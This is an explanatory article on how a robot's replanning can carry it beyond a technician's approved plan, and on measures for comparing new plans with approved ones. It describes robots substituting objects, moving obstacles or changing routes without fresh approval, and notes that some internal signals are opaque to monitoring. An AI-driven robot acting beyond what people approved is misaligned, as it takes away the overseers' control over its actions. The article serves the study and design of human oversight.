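# When a robot's change of plan voids a human's approval

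## What a person approves when approving a robot plan

A robot plan is a sequence of steps that takes a room from its current state to a goal a person has set. For decades engineers wrote these plans by hand or used planning programs that needed a hand-built description of every object and action. In some recent systems, a large language model (a program trained on text that answers in text) drafts the plan from an ordinary sentence, and a person reads and accepts it before the robot moves. The approved plan consists of the version the person accepted and the facts they had on the screen at the time.

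Once a robot is under way, a grasp may fail or somebody may leave a trolley in front of a door, and the planning software then produces a new plan or replaces the rest of the old one. Roboticists call this replanning. The robot now follows steps that no person has reviewed, under an approval given for different steps. This is harmless for some changes, but others ought to void the approval, so that the robot no longer has permission to carry out the whole plan, or the affected part, until a person makes a new decision on the changed plan (a fresh approval). Which changes should void an approval depends on what the person agreed to, and a single "yes" can leave that unclear.

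### A rack of samples and four changes

Take a laboratory robot with a wheeled base, one arm and a gripper. Such machines exist. *Kinematic Analysis and Integration of Vision Algorithms for a Mobile Manipulator* (2025) describes one that drives between the workstations of a largely automated chemistry laboratory and handles samples there. A technician wants a rack of samples, R1, in the cold store, and approves this plan:

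1. Drive to the bench by the north corridor.
2. Pick up rack R1 with the padded gripper.
3. Drive to the cold store.
4. Open its door.
5. Put R1 on shelf 2.
6. Drive back to the dock.

Now suppose that on four different days something gets in the way.

One day a trolley blocks the cold-store door, and the new plan has the robot move it. This adds a subgoal that the technician never saw. A subgoal is an intermediate result that the robot must reach, in this case "the trolley is clear of the door".

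On another, R1 is missing from the bench, and the new plan takes R2, a similar rack nearby. Looking similar is weak evidence that R2 can replace R1. *Labference* (2026), a collection of test tasks for laboratory robots, includes a task in which the robot has to put a vial in its assigned box among receptacles that look alike but have different roles.

The third change is to the route. The north corridor is closed, and the detour passes a bench where someone is working. In the last change, the padded gripper is out of service, so the robot fits a suction gripper instead.

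### The layers of a plan

A robot plan has five layers. The top layer is the goal, such as R1 on shelf 2. The second is the subgoals, such as R1 in the gripper and the door open. The third is the actions, each with its objects and tools, such as "pick up rack R1 with the padded gripper". Most of the technician's six steps belong to this layer. The fourth is the path for each action, which includes the line the base drives along and the curve the arm follows. The bottom layer is the motor commands that turn each wheel and joint.

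One approved line in a robot's plan can stand for many movements. *Representation Handoffs for OpenArm-Based Laboratory Mobile Manipulation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed laboratory robot on a mobile base. Its language model can choose only from a fixed list of skills and must name an object of a suitable type for each one. A call to move an object expands into a series of movements: reach above the object, descend, close the gripper, lift, place, release, retreat. Before every call, the software checks the scene again and works out the grasp and approach for the objects as they now stand. The same line can therefore produce different movements on different days, without any change to the plan a person would read. Shen and colleagues report only dry runs, so their work is evidence about how such a system fits together but not about how well the robot grasps.

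The lower layers also run too fast for anyone to approve each decision. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots built around language models, gives the rates for several systems. In one navigation system, a planner picks a target point in the camera image twice a second. A learned policy (a trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot motion) produces waypoints thirty times a second, and a conventional controller follows them. In another system, Helix, the upper model sends the learned policy only a vector of numbers, seven to nine times a second, and the policy acts 200 times a second.

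Speed is a smaller obstacle to approval than the vector, since a person could approve a path once and let the controller follow it. Qin and colleagues note that signals like the vector carry more information than words but are opaque to monitoring, whereas text, paths and waypoints can be checked but express less. A person can only approve what they can understand, and in some designs they can understand nothing more detailed than a sentence.

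### What the approver sees

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that exposes more of its stack than usual. The system controls two robot arms at a table. A camera locates the objects, and the software copies them into a physics simulation. The user types a task, such as clearing the table into a box, and a language model turns it into a sequence of named actions.

The screen shows these actions as a row of boxes, each with a high-level action and its parameters. For "pick and place", the parameters are the arm, the object, the position and angle of the grasp, and the end position. The user can open a box to see its low-level moves. "Pick and place" has nine: two moves to a set position, a grasp, four more moves, a release and a last move away. The user can play the plan in the simulation or step through it to see, for instance, whether a bowl released at the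 edge of a bin falls in or slides off. If something looks wrong, the user can retype the instruction, reorder or add actions, or change a parameter. The real arms move only when the user chooses to run the plan.

Even this detailed display omits motor commands and tools. It doesn't list tools because each arm carries one three-fingered gripper and no action takes a gripper as a parameter. If someone fitted suction cups instead, the text in every box would stay the same. The simulation also shows the scene as the camera recorded it, so it doesn't include a trolley that arrives later.

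Schroder and colleagues tested whether the extra detail helps by having 35 people plan kitchen tasks with three versions of the interface: the full one, one with only the high-level actions and no way to edit them, and one with no visible plan. People felt more in control with the full version than with no plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale) and found the robot more transparent (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). The high-level list did not differ significantly from no plan on either measure. The researchers conclude that seeing the high-level plan is not enough, which is a little strong because the list did not differ significantly from the full version either. People also reported a higher workload with the full version than with the list (about 38 against 30), but the difference was significant only for the easiest of the three tasks. Task success did not differ significantly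 between versions. Because these are mostly measures of how people felt, they don't show whether approval serves its purpose, such as whether someone reading the boxes would catch a wrong rack.

A different approach is to show the person a specification, a formal statement of what any acceptable plan must achieve. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a system called LIMP that translates an instruction into temporal logic, a notation for requirements about order and avoidance. For an instruction to take the rack to the shelf, the formula would have this shape:

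F(A & F(B & F(C & F D)))

Here F means "at some point from now on", A is "near the rack", B is "rack picked up", C is "near the shelf" and D is "rack released at the shelf". Each F sits inside the one before it, which fixes the order. (LIMP has only these three kinds of condition, being near, picking and releasing, so the cold-store door would need an addition.)

Few technicians would want to approve that formula as it stands, so LIMP follows it with a short text dialog. The user first sees a list of the objects the software extracted from the instruction, with any description that singles them out, such as a whiteboard "in front of" a toy, and answers yes or no to whether the list matches what they meant. The dialog then shows the subgoals in order, each as a logical expression with an English version beneath it. For the rack, the subgoals would be roughly: be near the rack and not yet have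 picked it up; have picked it up and not yet be near the shelf; be near the shelf and not yet have released it; have released it there. The user again answers yes or no, and if they answer no and explain the mistake, the language model tries again. The user can also see where the system has located each object in a three-dimensional view of the room, but the reported version offers no way to correct a wrong location.

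Such a check has real errors to catch. Quartey tested LIMP on 150 instructions without human correction, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. The sequence of subgoals matched what the instructor meant for 76 percent of the 37 instructions with complicated ordering. A newer model may well do better, but the underlying problem would remain. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of safety in robot manipulation, points out that if the translation is wrong, the planner optimizes for the wrong task. A proof that the plan satisfies the formula would not reveal that error.

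LIMP's robot could also take the wrong rack after a person has approved the formula. When the robot reaches an object it has to pick up, it takes a new photograph and searches it for something that fits the object's name. If the formula specifies only "rack", R1 has gone and R2 is in view, the search could return R2, and the robot would carry off the wrong samples without any change to the formula. The formula also omits the route and the gripper, so a detour past the occupied bench wouldn't change it either.

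### Three readings of the same "yes"

Suppose the technician has read the six steps and pressed the button. What has the robot permission to do?

On the narrowest reading, a person who approves a robot's plan allows the robot to carry out that exact sequence of actions and no other. Some systems are built this way. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a "propose-and-confirm" scheme for drone missions, in which nothing runs until the operator explicitly confirms it, and the confirmed instructions then go straight to the drone's control interface. The paper claims that this removes the risk of language-model errors during execution. But the drone would still carry out any error the operator overlooked, and the scheme can at best rule out errors that a model might introduce after the confirmation, as long as no model rewrites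 the plan in flight.

Approval of an "exact" sequence also depends on the level of detail it covers. If it covered motor commands, the first steering correction would void it. In practice, "exact" can only mean the sequence as the person saw it. Step 1 of the technician's plan specifies the north corridor, so a detour there breaks the sequence. Step 3 specifies no route, so a detour past the same occupied bench on the way to the cold store would still match the plan's text, even though the robot would by then be carrying the samples.

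On a wider reading, the "yes" permits any sequence of actions within stated limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a theoretical paper on software agents, calls such a region a "delegation envelope" and points out that institutions already ratify rules and leave individual actions to others. An action falls inside the envelope only if it passes all four tests, which concern its meaning, the evidence for it, procedure and the institution's own rules. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Where the tests rest on uncertain judgments, a more severe action needs higher confidence that it passes all four.

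The widest reading of an approval is that it permits the robot to reach the goal by any means. There is a serious argument for this reading. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* argues that nobody can fully specify a delegated task without losing the benefit of the other party's local knowledge, and that a helpful agent must often go beyond the literal request. A porter who found a trolley against the cold-store door would move it, and few people would want him to phone first. But the porter also knows not to move a trolley with an open flask on it, and the six steps of the plan include no such precaution.

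Comparing the readings requires specific limits. Suppose that, under the technician's limits, the robot may handle only rack R1 and may move nothing else except the cold-store door. It may take any route that stays at least a metre from people, and may use either the padded or the suction gripper.

| Change | This exact sequence | Any sequence within these limits | The goal by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
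| Move the trolley from the door | Ask again | Ask again | Go on |
| Take R2 in place of R1 | Ask again | Ask again | Ask again if the goal names R1; go on if it is only "a rack on shelf 2" |
| Pass the occupied bench | Ask again | Go on if the route keeps the metre | Go on |
| Use the suction gripper | Ask again | Go on | Go on |

Under the exact reading, the robot stops four times, including once for a gripper that the technician would have accepted without a second look. Under the goal reading, it can push a trolley even if it knows nothing about the load. R2 can fall outside even this widest permission, because a robot that delivers the wrong samples has missed the goal. But this is true only if the goal specifies which rack to deliver, and a summary like "put the rack in the cold store" does not.

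Software cannot work out afterwards which reading the person had in mind. The displays give hints at most. Someone who watches a plan run in SHRIMP's simulation sees one specific sequence, which suggests the narrow reading. In LIMP, the user confirms whether a list of subgoals matches their intention, which seems closer to approving the goal. In both cases the person only answers "yes", and the technician's button records nothing more. If the laboratory wants its approvals to hold within limits, somebody has to write down those limits, the metre and the two grippers, before the robot leaves the dock.

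## How a robot's plan changes while it is being carried out

Written limits start to matter when something goes wrong while the robot is carrying out the plan. The effect on the technician's six steps depends on how the robot's software detects the problem and how much of the plan it rewrites.

### The replanning loop

Suppose the robot has just closed its gripper on rack R1. A typical replanning loop then runs as follows:

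1. **Observe.** The robot takes a new camera image and reads its own sensors, such as how far the gripper has closed.
2. **Compare.** The software checks the observation against the result the action should have had: R1 is in the gripper and no longer on the bench.
3. **Decide.** If R1 is in the gripper, the robot carries on with the plan. If not, it tries the grasp again or requests a new plan.
4. **Generate.** A planner, often a language model, receives the goal, the observation and usually the old plan, and writes the steps that lead from the present state to the goal.
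5. **Pass on.** Motion software works out a grasp and a path for the first new action, and the arm moves.

A person could review the new steps between generating them and passing them on, but the loop runs perfectly well without one.

Two systems from 2022, SayCan and Inner Monologue, are the usual starting point for loops built on language models. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes both. In SayCan, a language model rates each of the robot's available skills against the instruction, and a second score estimates whether the robot can perform that skill from its current state. The software multiplies the two scores, runs the skill with the highest result and then chooses again. Inner Monologue adds text about successes, failures and changes in the scene to the language model's prompt, so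 that the model can recover from errors. A technician using SayCan would have no list of steps to approve, because the system chooses one skill at a time. Most later systems write out a plan that a person can read, but the software can change it afterwards.

### Comparing the scene with the plan

Guo, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *PLanAR*, describe a robot system that spells out what each action should achieve. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation in which every action has preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what must be true after it). For picking up the rack, they would be roughly:

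- Before: the gripper is empty, R1 is on the bench, and nothing is on top of R1.
- After: the gripper holds R1, and R1 is no longer on the bench.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes the goal and the current scene in this notation. A conventional planning program then finds a sequence of actions. Before each action, the vision-language model assesses from a camera image whether every precondition holds, and after the action it assesses the effects the same way. If a precondition fails, the system describes the scene again and makes a new plan. If an effect fails, the system checks again and retries the action. After the last action, it checks the goal.

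Guo and colleagues tested this with an arm that had to put three fruits in a bowl. Once the arm had grasped the second fruit, a person took the fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. Two simpler versions of the system carried on as if the gripper still held the fruit. In one, the model wrote the actions directly, and in the other, it used the planning language but made no checks. The full system, PLanAR, detected that the gripper no longer held the fruit. In the run that the paper describes in detail, PLanAR's first retry missed because the grasp position was inaccurate. It detected the miss, tried again and got all three fruits into the bowl.

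The person's interference simulates a slip or a missed grasp, which is a fair way to test recovery. In a laboratory, though, someone who takes rack R1 out of the gripper probably has a reason. PLanAR's published conditions cover where objects are and what the gripper holds, but not who moved them. A system limited to these conditions can't distinguish a technician taking the rack back from the robot dropping it, so the robot would pick the rack up again.

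The checks can also go wrong. Sorting three objects takes six checks, so a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets all six right only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). At 50 percent accuracy, it does so less than 2 percent of the time. On 61 checks from real runs, Gemini 3 Flash made no errors, while GPT-5.2 was right 58 percent of the time. Some models reported an empty gripper after a successful pick. Newer models may check better, but any false alarm can trigger replanning when nothing has gone wrong. If a laboratory voided the approval every time the robot replanned, its technicians would have to approve new plans partly because of camera errors.

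### When the robot replans

If a robot replans after every action, its plan is never more than one action out of date. Wang and colleagues tested whether this helps by having vision-language models plan four tasks, such as putting fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket. One planner replanned after every two actions, one halfway through the task, and one in effect only when an action failed.

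In all 12 combinations of task and model, the robot placed every object successfully more often when it replanned after a failure than when it never replanned. The average increase was 21.7 percent, and 7 of the 12 differences were statistically significant. Replanning more often than that added less benefit. The planner that replanned every two actions completed the most tasks in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were significant. Wang and colleagues point out that the model can correct a mistake or make a new one each time it replans.

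The scenes were deliberately static, so no object moved unless the robot moved it. That makes the result hard to apply to a corridor where people leave trolleys. But it suggests that frequently rewriting the plan has little value when nothing around the robot has changed, and a laboratory that wants few interruptions can probably avoid frequent rewriting in a room where little else moves.

Showing the planners their old plan made a larger difference. With the old plan and a record of which actions had worked, they completed more tasks in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28.2 percent on average. Thirteen of those 21 differences were significant. The planners broke the task's rules less often when they revised a plan, but in most comparisons they also corrected fewer existing violations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the earlier plan. Such a planner should depart less from what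 a person approved, although the experiment did not measure how much the plans differed. It would also tend to keep any mistake the person had missed.

At the other extreme, the software can wait until the end of the plan before checking anything. Guo and colleagues tried this with a stack of blocks, moving the target block during the first grasp. With no checks at all, the robot never built the stack correctly. With a check only at the end, it kept stacking on top of the early mistake and then had to plan from a more complicated state, which took extra actions. Checking after each action took longer but caught the mistake early. A late check has another drawback for the technician. A robot that missed R1 at the bench would drive to the cold store, open the door and make the movements of putting down a rack it didn't have. Its new plan would then have to start from the cold store, without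 the rack.

A plan can also become inadequate even when every action has succeeded. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) presents Robust-TAMP, a system for cases in which a robot opens a container and finds an object nobody mentioned. The system first decides whether the object calls for new action. It does if the object is part of the task and the remaining steps don't deal with it, or if the object is irrelevant but occupies a spot where the robot needs to put something. For example, the robot needs to move an irrelevant phone only if it is in the place meant for a mug.

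When the researchers dropped this test and replanned for every newly visible object, success in four simulated kitchen tasks stayed at 95 percent, but calls to the planning model rose from 4.2 to 5.5 per trial. By avoiding calls, the test also gives the plan fewer occasions to change. As described, the test would not catch the technician's trolley, because the trolley stops the robot from opening a door, not from placing an object. The robot would probably discover the obstruction only when it tried to open the door.

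### How much of the plan changes

LERa, short for "Look, Explain, Replan" (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, *LERa*, 2025), rewrites all the remaining steps of a robot's plan when a separate checker reports that an action has failed. In the Look step, a vision-language model receives the camera image and the failed action, describes the scene and suggests causes. In the Explain step, it uses that description, the instruction and the old plan to explain in ordinary text how to fix the problem. In the Replan step, it turns the explanation into a list of actions the robot can perform. The robot starts on the new list without any check that it is feasible.

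In one household simulator, the researchers changed the state of an object in half of the tasks, for instance by leaving a microwave door open. LERa raised the success rate from 50 to 94 percent there, and from 32 to 54 percent in a harder simulator, in rooms set aside for testing. On a real arm, LERa replanned successfully in 15 of 18 series. But it depends heavily on the checker. In a separate test with a weaker model, success in the harder simulator fell from 36 to 20.5 percent when the checker's error rate rose from 5 to 15 percent.

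In one of the real runs, the instruction was "Remove the apple and the lemon from the table", and the object detector had misidentified a green pear as an apple. The arm failed to lift the pear, and LERa had it try again. After the pear had turned slightly, the model identified that it wasn't an apple, deleted "pick apple" from the plan and continued with the rest. The deletion was correct, since there was no apple. But the same process could delete R1 from the technician's plan if the model misread a label. The robot would then finish the remaining steps and return to the dock without having moved the rack.

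Robust-TAMP makes a smaller change after a discovery. It keeps the remaining steps in order and inserts a block of corrective actions among them. If a later step would otherwise go wrong, the model labels the block urgent and the robot carries it out next. Other blocks can wait. While the model writes the correction, the robot continues with any steps that don't involve the affected objects or places.

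Vijayakumar and colleagues compared insertion with rewriting the whole rest of the plan. Rewriting lowered success from 95 to 75 percent in the kitchen tasks and from about 87 to 57 percent in the grill tasks, where meat had to be cooked before serving. Robust-TAMP succeeded in 92.1 percent of all 140 simulated trials, compared with 45.0 percent for Inner Monologue running on the same model. The researchers also tried five settings on a real arm, but these percentages all come from simulation.

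Insertion may also make changes easier to review, although the experiment didn't test this. A technician asked to approve the change would see one new line about the trolley among six familiar ones. With a full rewrite, they would have to reread the entire plan to find what had changed. Robust-TAMP offers this advantage only for discoveries, because its model generates a complete new sequence when an action fails.

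*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes changes at a lower level, rewriting the code that moves the arm. An episode lasts 500 control steps. Every 50 steps, GPT-5.5 receives images from two cameras, the positions of the objects and the code it wrote last time, and writes a new Python function. The sentence that states the goal stays in the prompt throughout. The simulated arm completed 20 of 57 tasks (35.1 percent) with this loop, and 2 (3.5 percent) with code written only once at the start.

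The confidence intervals for the two versions overlap in at least the simplest group of tasks, although the paper claims they don't overlap in any group. In that group, 6 successes in 10 give an interval of about 31 to 83 percent, and 1 in 10 gives about 2 to 40 percent. The overall difference is still convincing. Recovery from a failed grasp was much less reliable. Of 75 pick-and-place episodes, 55 included a failed grasp, and the arm later lifted the object in 15 of those (27.3 percent), typically three rewrites after the miss. Each rewrite took about 19 seconds. The simulator supplied exact object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

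Code of this kind complicates approval in a way that a list of actions doesn't, because the model can save useful functions in a shared library for use in later episodes. The researchers emptied the library before each task in their main test, but in ordinary use it would grow. The technician could then approve tomorrow's errand without knowing that some of the robot's motions come from code the model wrote during today's errand.

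A system can also try the smallest change first. *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that begins with the motions in the original program. If the target has shifted a little, the system shifts the recorded grasping motion by the same amount. If that fails or doesn't apply, it uses a prepared recovery skill, such as a new grasp computed from the object's shape or a learned policy for grasping. A language model writes new code only if the original program has ended or faults persist.

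The original program, which already had its own retries, succeeded in 58.7 percent of 801 simulated cases with scheduled disturbances such as a moved target, a slipping grasp or a shifted destination. Reusing and shifting its motions raised the success rate to 73.7 percent, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 77.7 percent. With model-written code as well, success reached 81.9 percent, but that version was allowed up to 400 extra control steps, so the last gain may not be due to the code. The average time per case rose from 5.5 to 19.6 seconds.

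Most of the improvement therefore came from adjustments that would not change any line of an approved plan. This is partly because none of the disturbances removed an object or blocked a route. If R1 is missing from the bench, shifting the old motion by a few centimetres won't help. But for the slips and nudges that make up much of a robot's trouble, a laboratory could often avoid a new plan.

### Which systems could make the four changes

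None of these experiments involved the technician's four changes, but the designs suggest which ones each system could introduce. Most of the systems are robot arms at a table, so the third column covers any altered path, not only a detour through a building.

| System | Move the trolley | Take R2 instead of R1 | Change the path | Fit the suction gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LERa (Pchelintsev and colleagues) | Yes, if the robot has an action for it | Yes, when it rewrites the remaining steps | Yes, in the motion software | Only if someone adds an action for it |
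| PLanAR (Guo and colleagues) | Yes, if the robot has an action for it | Yes, when it lists the objects again | Yes | No action for it |
| Robust-TAMP (Vijayakumar and colleagues) | Yes, if the robot has an action for it | Yes, after a failed action | Yes | No action for it |
| VLCP (Naouali and colleagues) | Possible in new code | Possible in new code | Yes, at every rewrite | No, the arm has one gripper |
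| DiMuRe (Yi and colleagues) | Possible in the late code | By mistaking one rack for the other, or in the late code | Yes | No, but it can change its grasping method |

None of these five papers describes, in its main text, a check of a new plan against an earlier human approval. The systems do check whether the robot has the action, whether the arm can reach, whether the grasp held, and whether the goal is complete. If the goal is loosely worded, all of these checks could pass while the robot carries off R2. This is not a criticism of research on whether a robot can finish its task, but a laboratory that installs such a system would have to add its own check against the approval.

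PLanAR can change the goal as well as the plan. When it replans, it passes the original instruction through the vision-language model again, and the model generates a new goal and a new description of the scene. Guo and colleagues report that models sometimes add redundant goals, especially in a crossword task, and that the robot then performs unnecessary actions. The robot could therefore be working towards an extra goal even though the technician's instruction hasn't changed.

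These systems are least equipped to change to the suction gripper, because their robots have no action for swapping grippers. *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest case, an assembly robot that changes its choice when a worker corrects it, for example by saying "pass me a larger tool." One model picks from a list of candidates, and another checks the pick against the worker's words before the robot moves. A further check compares images from before and after the movement. On the real robot, the first choice of tool was right in every trial, but the choice after a correction was right in only 75 percent. The robot gives up if the check before movement rejects three picks, because further attempts in simulation tended to repeat the same bad candidates.

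Unlike the technician, the worker in that case has asked for a change. But "larger" doesn't identify a tool, and a model, rather than the worker, confirms the selection. Because one correction in four goes wrong, the request is a weak substitute for approving the tool itself. The robot in the example also fetches its tool from a holder, whereas a new gripper on its own arm would affect every later grasp.

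Some robot models can change what the robot does without a replanning step. Guo and colleagues compared PLanAR with π0.5, a learned policy from Physical Intelligence that they trained further on 40 sorting demonstrations. π0.5 sometimes grasped food when told to pick a toy, so the object changed although the instruction had not. π0.5 is an older model, and Physical Intelligence published π0.7 in 2026. Guo and colleagues also tested PLanAR with a Gemini Robotics model from Google DeepMind doing all the planning and checking, and the system completed half of 20 sorting trials. In that role, the Gemini model writes plans that a person could compare with an approved version. Figure's Helix passes on only a vector of numbers, so a person has no such text to compare.

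### Changes of path in Viam and MoveIt

Ordinary motion software also replans, without a language model. Viam, a platform for building and running robots, has a motion service that can drive a wheeled base to a destination. The program that requests the trip can set how far the robot may drift from its planned path. If the robot drifts farther, the service plans a new path to the same destination. The new plan keeps the trip's execution identifier, which the requesting program uses to track the trip's progress.

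That is a sensible way to track one errand, but if the laboratory files the technician's approval under the execution identifier, a detour past the occupied bench would appear to have the approval given for the north corridor. The drift limit doesn't solve this, because it measures the robot's distance from its path, not from people. A robot allowed to drift by two metres could come within the technician's one-metre limit without triggering a new plan.

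MoveIt, the open-source motion-planning software that Kato and colleagues use for their robot, leaves more of the choice to the programmer. A program can have MoveIt plan and execute a movement in a single request, and can allow replanning in that request. If something then blocks the rest of the path, MoveIt can plan another path to the same goal. Alternatively, the program can request only a plan, store the resulting trajectory (the timed sequence of arm positions), show it to a person, and later send that same trajectory to be executed, in which case MoveIt does not replan.

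The single request suits a technician who has approved the destination and doesn't mind how the arm gets there, while the stored trajectory suits one who has approved only a particular movement. A stored trajectory can go out of date while the technician is deciding whether to approve it. If somebody puts a flask in the arm's way during that time, MoveIt won't find a way around it, so the laboratory needs some other safeguard to stop the arm before it reaches the flask.

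## Measuring how far a new plan departs from the approved one

A laboratory needs a way to compare a robot's new plan with the approved one. Researchers in automated planning have compared plans for decades, mostly to save computing time or to avoid disrupting work under way. Their measures count changed actions, changed facts about the world, or changed dependencies between steps. Another measure, for movements, is the distance between two paths.

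### Counting changed actions

A common measure dates from 2006, when Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. It counts the actions that the new plan drops and the actions that it adds:

D = |old − new| + |new − old|

Here "old − new" means the actions in the old plan that are missing from the new one, and the bars mean "the number of". An action that occurs twice counts twice. A lower total means a more stable plan. Saetti and Scala (2025) use the same formula in *Optimally stable plan repair*. One reason they give for stability, which applies directly to approvals, is that people who have put considerable effort into validating a plan can follow a similar replacement more easily.

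To apply the formula to the technician's six steps, we write each step as an action with its details. Step 2 becomes "pick up R1, padded gripper", and step 5 becomes "put R1 on shelf 2". We also assume that the software records a route for every drive and that step 6 uses the north corridor, as step 1 does.

If the robot takes R2 instead of R1, steps 2 and 5 change. The new plan drops two actions and adds two, so D is 4. D is also 4 if the robot takes R1 but drives through a different, empty corridor in steps 1 and 6, because this also replaces two actions. The first change leaves the wrong samples in the cold store, while the second may take an extra minute. They score the same because D counts every action as one, whatever its consequences.

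The scores for the other changes make even less sense. Fitting the suction gripper adds one action and alters step 2, so it scores 3. Pushing the trolley away from the door scores 1 if the robot has a single action for it, even if the trolley holds an open flask. A laboratory that required fresh approval for scores of 4 or more would interrupt the technician about an empty corridor but let the robot push the trolley without asking.

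The score also depends on how the software represents the plan. If it recorded no route for step 6, the change of corridor would score 2. If a planner merged steps 1 and 2 into a single "fetch R1" action, the score would be 3, although the robot would do exactly what the technician approved. *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* warns more generally that plans that differ in form can be identical in meaning.

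To judge whether an approval still applies, the laboratory should compare the approved plan with the completed steps plus the newly planned ones. Otherwise a robot that had finished five of its six steps would appear to have dropped those five. In an example from Saetti and Scala, an agent crossing a grid meets a wall after the first of seven planned moves. One new route takes six moves and has a distance of 11 from the old plan. Another goes back around the wall and rejoins the old route. It takes eight moves but has a distance of only 7. Both distances count the move already made as a dropped action, because neither new route repeats it.

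### Order, states, links and paths

Fox and colleagues' count does not depend on the order of actions. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, correct this by finding the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order and adding up the actions left over in each. Suppose the technician's plan included reading the rack's label before picking up the rack. A new plan that only reversed those two steps would score 0 on Fox and colleagues' count and 2 on Patrón and Birch's.

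Patrón and Birch also compare the states in which the two plans should end. A state is a list of facts, each true or false, and they count the facts that differ. Their combined measure is:

proximity = 1 − α × (left-over actions ÷ all actions in both plans) − (1 − α) × (differing facts ÷ all facts)

The weight α is normally 0.5, and identical plans have a proximity of 1. Taking R2 alters at least three facts about the final state: R1 is not on shelf 2, R2 is, and R2 is no longer on the bench. Using the other corridor alters none of the facts about the final state. Comparing states therefore distinguishes these two changes of plan, which counting actions could not do.

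The division can hide that difference again. If the software keeps 1,000 facts about the laboratory, the proximity is 0.832 with the wrong rack and 0.833 with the other corridor. A threshold on the combined number would almost never separate the two, so a laboratory would do better to look at the list of changed facts.

Comparing only the final states also ignores the route. If the robot drives past the occupied bench, it still ends at the dock with R1 on shelf 2. The software could instead compare every state along the way. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) traces this method, along with comparing actions and comparing causal links, to work by Srivastava and colleagues in 2007. Comparing states would reveal the detour only if they included a fact such as "the robot is within a metre of a person".

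A causal link records which step supplies something that another step needs. Step 4 supplies an open door, for instance, and step 5 needs one. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, apply the add-and-drop formula to these links:

D (links) = |old links − new links| + |new links − old links|

This distance can be above zero even when both plans contain the same actions. When R2 replaces R1, the plan loses the links that supply "R1 is on the bench" to step 2 and "R1 is in the gripper" to step 5. It gains two similar links for R2, so the distance is at least 4. If the robot takes the other corridor, step 1 still brings it to the bench and step 6 still returns it to the dock, so no link changes as long as the software identifies steps by number.

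For a path, the usual approach is geometric. Take each point on the new path, find the nearest point on the approved path, and keep the largest of those distances:

d = max over p on the new path of (min over q on the approved path of |p − q|)

This is the directed Hausdorff distance. It is zero even if the robot drives the approved corridor in the wrong direction. The Fréchet distance accounts for direction. If two people joined by a cord each walk one of the paths from start to finish without turning back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest cord that lets both of them finish. Neither distance depends on the robot's speed or on who is standing beside the path.

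| Change | Actions dropped and added | Final facts that differ | Causal links dropped and added | Largest distance from the approved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 in place of R1 | 4 | At least 3 | At least 4 | The gap between the racks |
| Steps 1 and 6 through an empty corridor | 4 | 0 | 0 | The distance to that corridor |
| Steps 1 and 6 past an occupied bench | 4 | 0 | 0 | The distance to that route |

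Taking the wrong rack is the smallest change in the table if only the path is measured. No column distinguishes the empty corridor from the occupied bench unless the two routes happen to lie at different distances.

*Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics* describes a trade-off between general-purpose and domain-specific distances. General-purpose distances need little preparation but can miss differences that matter to users. Distances built on the features of a particular field are more useful, but encoding those features may take a lot of work. A laboratory could, for example, give a changed rack a weight of 100 and a changed corridor a weight of 1, but someone would first have to judge which changes are material, because the distance formula can't determine that.

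### Planners that stay close to the old plan

Even a crude measure of the distance between two plans can help a planner make fewer changes, which leaves less to check. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues call the effort of comparing an old plan with its replacement "reverification complexity". One of their examples is a planetary rover, whose changed plans must satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board.

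Fox and colleagues compared planning from scratch with plan repair, which edits the existing plan. Repair kept more of the old plan and could be faster. Saetti and Scala developed a method that guarantees a new plan as close as possible to the old one. It scores each reused action as zero and each added or dropped action as one, and an ordinary planner then looks for the solution with the lowest total.

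They tested this on seven kinds of problem from a 2018 planning competition, after disturbing the starting state with one, two or five random actions. With the Delfi1 planner, the average distance from the old plan fell in all seven, in one case from 37.5 to 10.4. Delfi1 solved only 222 of the 318 problems this way, against 243 without using the old plan. The guarantee requires a planner that finds an optimal solution. With a planner that returns any reasonable solution, the average distance in one kind of problem rose from about 683 to 1,028. Each attempt could take up to 30 minutes, which is too long for a robot standing in a corridor, although a six-step plan should take far less time.

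Saetti and Scala also allow several validated plans as a starting point and measure the distance to the nearest. That makes sense for reusing experience, but checking an approval has to use the plan approved for the current errand. Otherwise, if the technician approved the same errand for R2 last week, a plan that now takes R2 by mistake would have a distance of zero because it matches last week's plan.

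Other planners keep their changes in one part of the plan. In hierarchical planning, the software breaks a large task, such as "store the rack", into smaller tasks and then into single actions, forming a tree. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three algorithms that repair such trees. Two of them, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, try to change as small a part of the tree as possible. The third, Rewrite, requires the new plan to begin with exactly the actions already carried out, but gives no preference to the rest of the old plan.

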